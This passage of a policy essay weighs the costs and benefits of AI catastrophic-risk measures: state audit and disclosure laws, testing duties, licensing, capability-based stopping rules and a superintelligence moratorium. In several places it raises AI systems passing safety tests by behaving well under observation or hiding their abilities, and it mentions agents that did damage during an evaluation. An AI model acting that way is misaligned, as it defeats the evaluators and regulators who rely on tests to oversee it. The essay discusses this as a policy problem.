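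The Illinois law only partly makes the shift that the law firm Cooley (2026) sees in it, from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate text from May, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the findings. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

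The principle that supports disclosure also supports audits, because audits make the disclosed information more reliable. Audits cost more than disclosure, but still very little compared with these companies' revenue. They cannot supply a safety standard that the framework lacks. The fines are also modest. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category.

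### How much a testing duty would have to achieve

None of these state laws specifies which tests a model must pass. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis when officials know a rule's costs but not its benefits. In his simplest example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is justified without estimating any probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. If Congress required an outside test of every new frontier model before release, the lowest possible benefit would be zero, so the analyst would have to ask how much the rule must reduce risk to justify its cost.

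The costs here assume that eight companies each release five new models a year and that each model needs one test costing $25 million. The 40 tests then cost $1 billion a year. If each test also delays a release by two weeks, and users lose $100 million of benefits during each delay, the total is $5 billion a year. The calculation uses Sunstein's value of $6 million per life.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Yearly cut in probability that covers $1 billion | Yearly cut that covers $5 billion |
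|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage at the state laws' threshold | $1 billion | One whole incident a year | Five a year |
| 200,000 deaths | $1.2 trillion | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 240 |
| 20 million deaths | $120 trillion | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Extinction, at Posner's minimum | $600 trillion | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Extinction, 8 billion lives | $48,000 trillion | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 9.6 million |

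Almost all of the duty's value comes from preventing the larger disasters in the lower rows of the table. The duty would not be worthwhile if it prevented only the smallest disasters covered by the state laws, because there is no sign that AI causes one every year.

Whether a cut of one in 120,000 is plausible depends on the size of the existing risk. In 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%, or about one in 20,500 a year if spread evenly. At Posner's price, the tests would then have to remove about 3% of the risk to cover a cost of $1 billion, or 17% to cover $5 billion. With the AI experts' median of 3%, they would have to remove about 0.4% or 2%. If the true risk is a hundred times lower than the superforecasters thought, as Narayanan and Kapoor might suspect, even the cheaper version could not pay for itself at Posner's price,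 but it could at the higher price by removing about 4% of the risk.

The expected-value version of Sunstein's principle is therefore enough to justify a testing duty, even when people disagree considerably about the probability. The case for the duty depends much more on whether the tests work. If dangerous systems can pass by behaving well under observation, the duty costs the same but removes none of the risk. Sunstein also warns that breakeven analysis fails when the possible harms have no known probability and no upper limit, because there is then no range of benefits to compare with the cost.

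### What American guidance tells analysts to do

A federal agency that proposed such a duty would have to follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version recommends breakeven analysis for important effects that an agency cannot quantify. It offers little guidance on catastrophes of unknown probability, and Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* calls that guidance vague.

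That 2022 post proposes replacement wording. Under it, an agency would state that it could not quantify the likelihood of an outcome, explain why the outcome matters and summarise the credible evidence. It would have to consider unlikely catastrophes as long as the analysis did not rest on "pure conjecture". It would then describe several scenarios and could compare them using methods that need no probabilities, such as α-maxmin, which weights the worst case against the best.

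Phillips-Robins drafted a rival amendment in the same year that told agencies to give numbers even for extreme risks, whereas the Legal Planet draft lets officials leave the probability blank in some cases. The Legal Planet wording seems more honest for AI, since a minister or judge could mistake a made-up figure for a measured one. Phillips-Robins also proposed an executive order requiring each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, with expert estimates of their probability. These reports would be useful under either draft because they would require agencies to look for such risks.

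The budget office revised the circular in November 2023. The new version lowered the main discount rate to 2%, from the 3% and 7% that analysts had used, and let agencies allow for risk aversion. A benefit thirty years away counts for 13% of its value at 7%, and 55% at 2%. The change matters less if an AI catastrophe is expected within five years, since a benefit five years away counts for 71% of its value at 7% and 91% at 2%. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 text. Federal analysts are therefore back to the guidance that the Legal Planet post criticised, though state legislatures never had to follow it.

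### Licensing

New York's disclosure requirement resembles a licence, but the state will have no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the state will know how to reach a developer after an accident.

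Under a real licensing scheme, a company would have to show officials that a system was safe enough before releasing it, as drug makers must with new drugs. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as the strong precautionary principle requires, but the standard can be lower than perfect safety. For example, officials applying Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would grant the licence if the company showed that the chance of danger was below the level at which restriction becomes the better choice. In the invented AI table, that level is about 5.8%, or about 0.6% if the worst outcome is −10,000.

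It is hard to see how a company could show this. If 200 frontier models had been released without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule of thumb would give 95% confidence that the chance per release is below 3/200, or 1.5%. That meets the first standard but not the second. It also assumes that the next system will resemble the previous 200, which people who fear more capable systems deny. If nobody can set an upper limit on the danger, officials will refuse every application, and licensing will in effect be a ban. Justifying it will then require maximin and the low-stakes-gain condition, which a ban has great trouble meeting.

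Officials must also decide which systems need a licence. California's legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. It told a state department to review the law's definitions every year. A licensing scheme with a fixed threshold for computing power would miss a growing number of dangerous systems as developers learned to build equally capable ones with less computing power.

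### Stopping rules

A stopping rule allows development until a system shows a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen. The developer must then halt until its safeguards are good enough. SB 53 requires large developers to define such capability thresholds and explain how they respond when a system reaches one. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, and the law does not require anyone to stop.

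A company that promises in its framework to stop and then carries on has broken the law, and New York can fine it. But the company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer approaching its own threshold could lawfully move it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. Companies that sign the EU's code promise to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

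Such rules look attractive in the invented AI table. Suppose evaluators flag a dangerous capability in every dangerous system and in one in five safe systems, and the regulator restricts every flagged system. The worst outcome is then −20, the same as under immediate restriction, but four in five safe systems bring the full benefit of 100. This reverses Elster's case, since the stopping rule does better if things go well.

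If the evaluators miss even one dangerous system in a thousand, the worst outcome is again −1,000 and strict maximin again favors restricting everything. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less sensitive to such misses. If the evaluators catch nine dangerous systems in ten and the chance of danger is between 1% and 10%, the lowest expected values are 67 for the stopping rule, 34 for restriction and −10 for permission. The stopping rule remains better than immediate restriction until the chance of danger reaches about 33%.

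A capability threshold helps only if evaluators can recognise the capability before the system does damage with it. That condition is in doubt because July's agents did their damage during the evaluation.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. The following month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for two decades, published a draft treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's legal threshold for a frontier model.

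Maximin gives the most direct argument for a moratorium on superintelligence, since it is the only listed measure that aims to rule out the worst case. Such a moratorium also comes closer than a ban on all advanced AI to meeting Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure. People could keep their current systems, along with new specialised ones, and give up only what superintelligence would add. But someone who expects superintelligence to add centuries of healthy life would still care a great deal about that gain.

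The treaty would give up more, because it would stop companies from training many systems that nobody thinks could end the world. Inspectors cannot test for superintelligence before it exists, so the drafters had to restrict something measurable, such as computing power. They also had to set the cap well below the dangerous level, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

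A moratorium does much worse than a testing duty in a breakeven analysis. If a moratorium cost 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year, it would have to lower the yearly probability of extinction by 0.18 percentage points to break even at Posner's valuation of extinction. The upper-quartile estimate among AI experts in 2022 was 12% by 2100, or about 0.15% a year, so even removing all of that risk would not be enough. If extinction is valued at $48,000 trillion, the moratorium would have to remove about 6% of the yearly risk implied by the experts' median estimate, or nearly half of that implied by the superforecasters'. These calculations spread the risk evenly over the century. Someone who expects most of it in the next ten years will find a moratorium far easier to defend.

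Officials who support a ban need to believe that the danger is high or near, value human survival well above Posner's minimum, or follow maximin and accept the losses. They also have to judge whether other states would comply and whether the ban might cause a different disaster.

The terms for lifting the ban are also a problem. The statement does say what would end it, which many precautions do not. But the experts of 2022 debated for months and hardly changed their views, so "broad scientific consensus" may never arrive, and the moratorium would then be permanent without anyone having decided that it should be. The demand for public support rests on the idea that a few companies should not gamble with everyone's lives unless everyone has had a say, not on public opinion being evidence of how dangerous superintelligence is. That idea resembles Buchak's argument about taking risks on behalf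 of others, and it does not depend on Knightian uncertainty.

### Acting beforehand or compensating afterwards

Tokson would support at least the cheaper of these measures now. In 2024 he called SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, "a small step in the right direction". He preferred meaningful regulation even to a flexible wait-and-see policy. But he departed somewhat from maximin by accepting that regulation could be wrong on other grounds, for example if the uncertain benefits it blocked were likely to outweigh the uncertain harms.

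Howell thinks such laws mistakenly rely on the kind of risk management that companies learned with older software, which engineers could specify and check. Generative AI adapts continually and works inside human institutions that are hard to predict, so nobody can list its possible harms in advance. She would write separate rules for each use of AI and rely on redress and insurance when something goes wrong.

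Her criticism applies to SB 53. A developer can set thresholds only for capabilities it has thought of, and its framework may make officials more confident than they should be. Her remedy, redress, suits the harms that the state laws call catastrophic, because a large technology company or its insurers could pay for $1 billion of damage. But it stops working long before extinction, at roughly the point where Sunstein's definition of catastrophe begins. At $6 million a life, 200,000 deaths come to $1.2 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any company. Once a possible loss exceeds everything a company owns, a larger loss gives it no further reason to be careful.

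Rules for particular uses also miss systems that no customer is using. Rules for hospitals or banks would not have covered the July attack, which came from systems under test. The state laws do cover internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks from using its own models internally, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of those risks. A state can combine the two approaches, since New York's act leaves victims' existing legal rights alone, and a state could add compulsory insurance to a duty to report.

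### What "do something" leaves open

Phillips-Robins objects that the precautionary principle offers little more guidance than "Do something!" He imagines an official who follows maximin and asks which policy would rule out the worst possible pandemic. No policy can guarantee that. Many would make such a pandemic less likely, but there is not enough money for all of them, and some interfere with others.

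With AI too, a catastrophe remains possible after audits, tests and licences, and even under a moratorium, since a secret laboratory could break it. Some of the measures also conflict. Outside testers need deep access to a model, but giving more people access makes it more likely that someone will steal the weights. Researchers learn how to test new systems by working on them, and a long moratorium would end that work.

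A defender of maximin can answer that the principle determines only whether to act, and that officials should use another method to decide how. American agencies already have one, cost-effectiveness analysis, which finds the cheapest way to reach a given target. It can rank precautions even when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. If audits remove 5% of the risk for $1 billion and tests remove 20% for $5 billion, audits remove more risk per dollar whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in ten.

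The ranking is only as good as those percentages, which are as hard to estimate for AI as anything else in the subject. They may also depend on facts the official does not know. Tests might remove a fifth of the risk if dangerous systems are too clumsy to hide what they are doing, but almost none of it if they can hide it, and the risk itself is probably higher if they can. The official would then have to judge how likely each case is before deciding which measure to adopt first.
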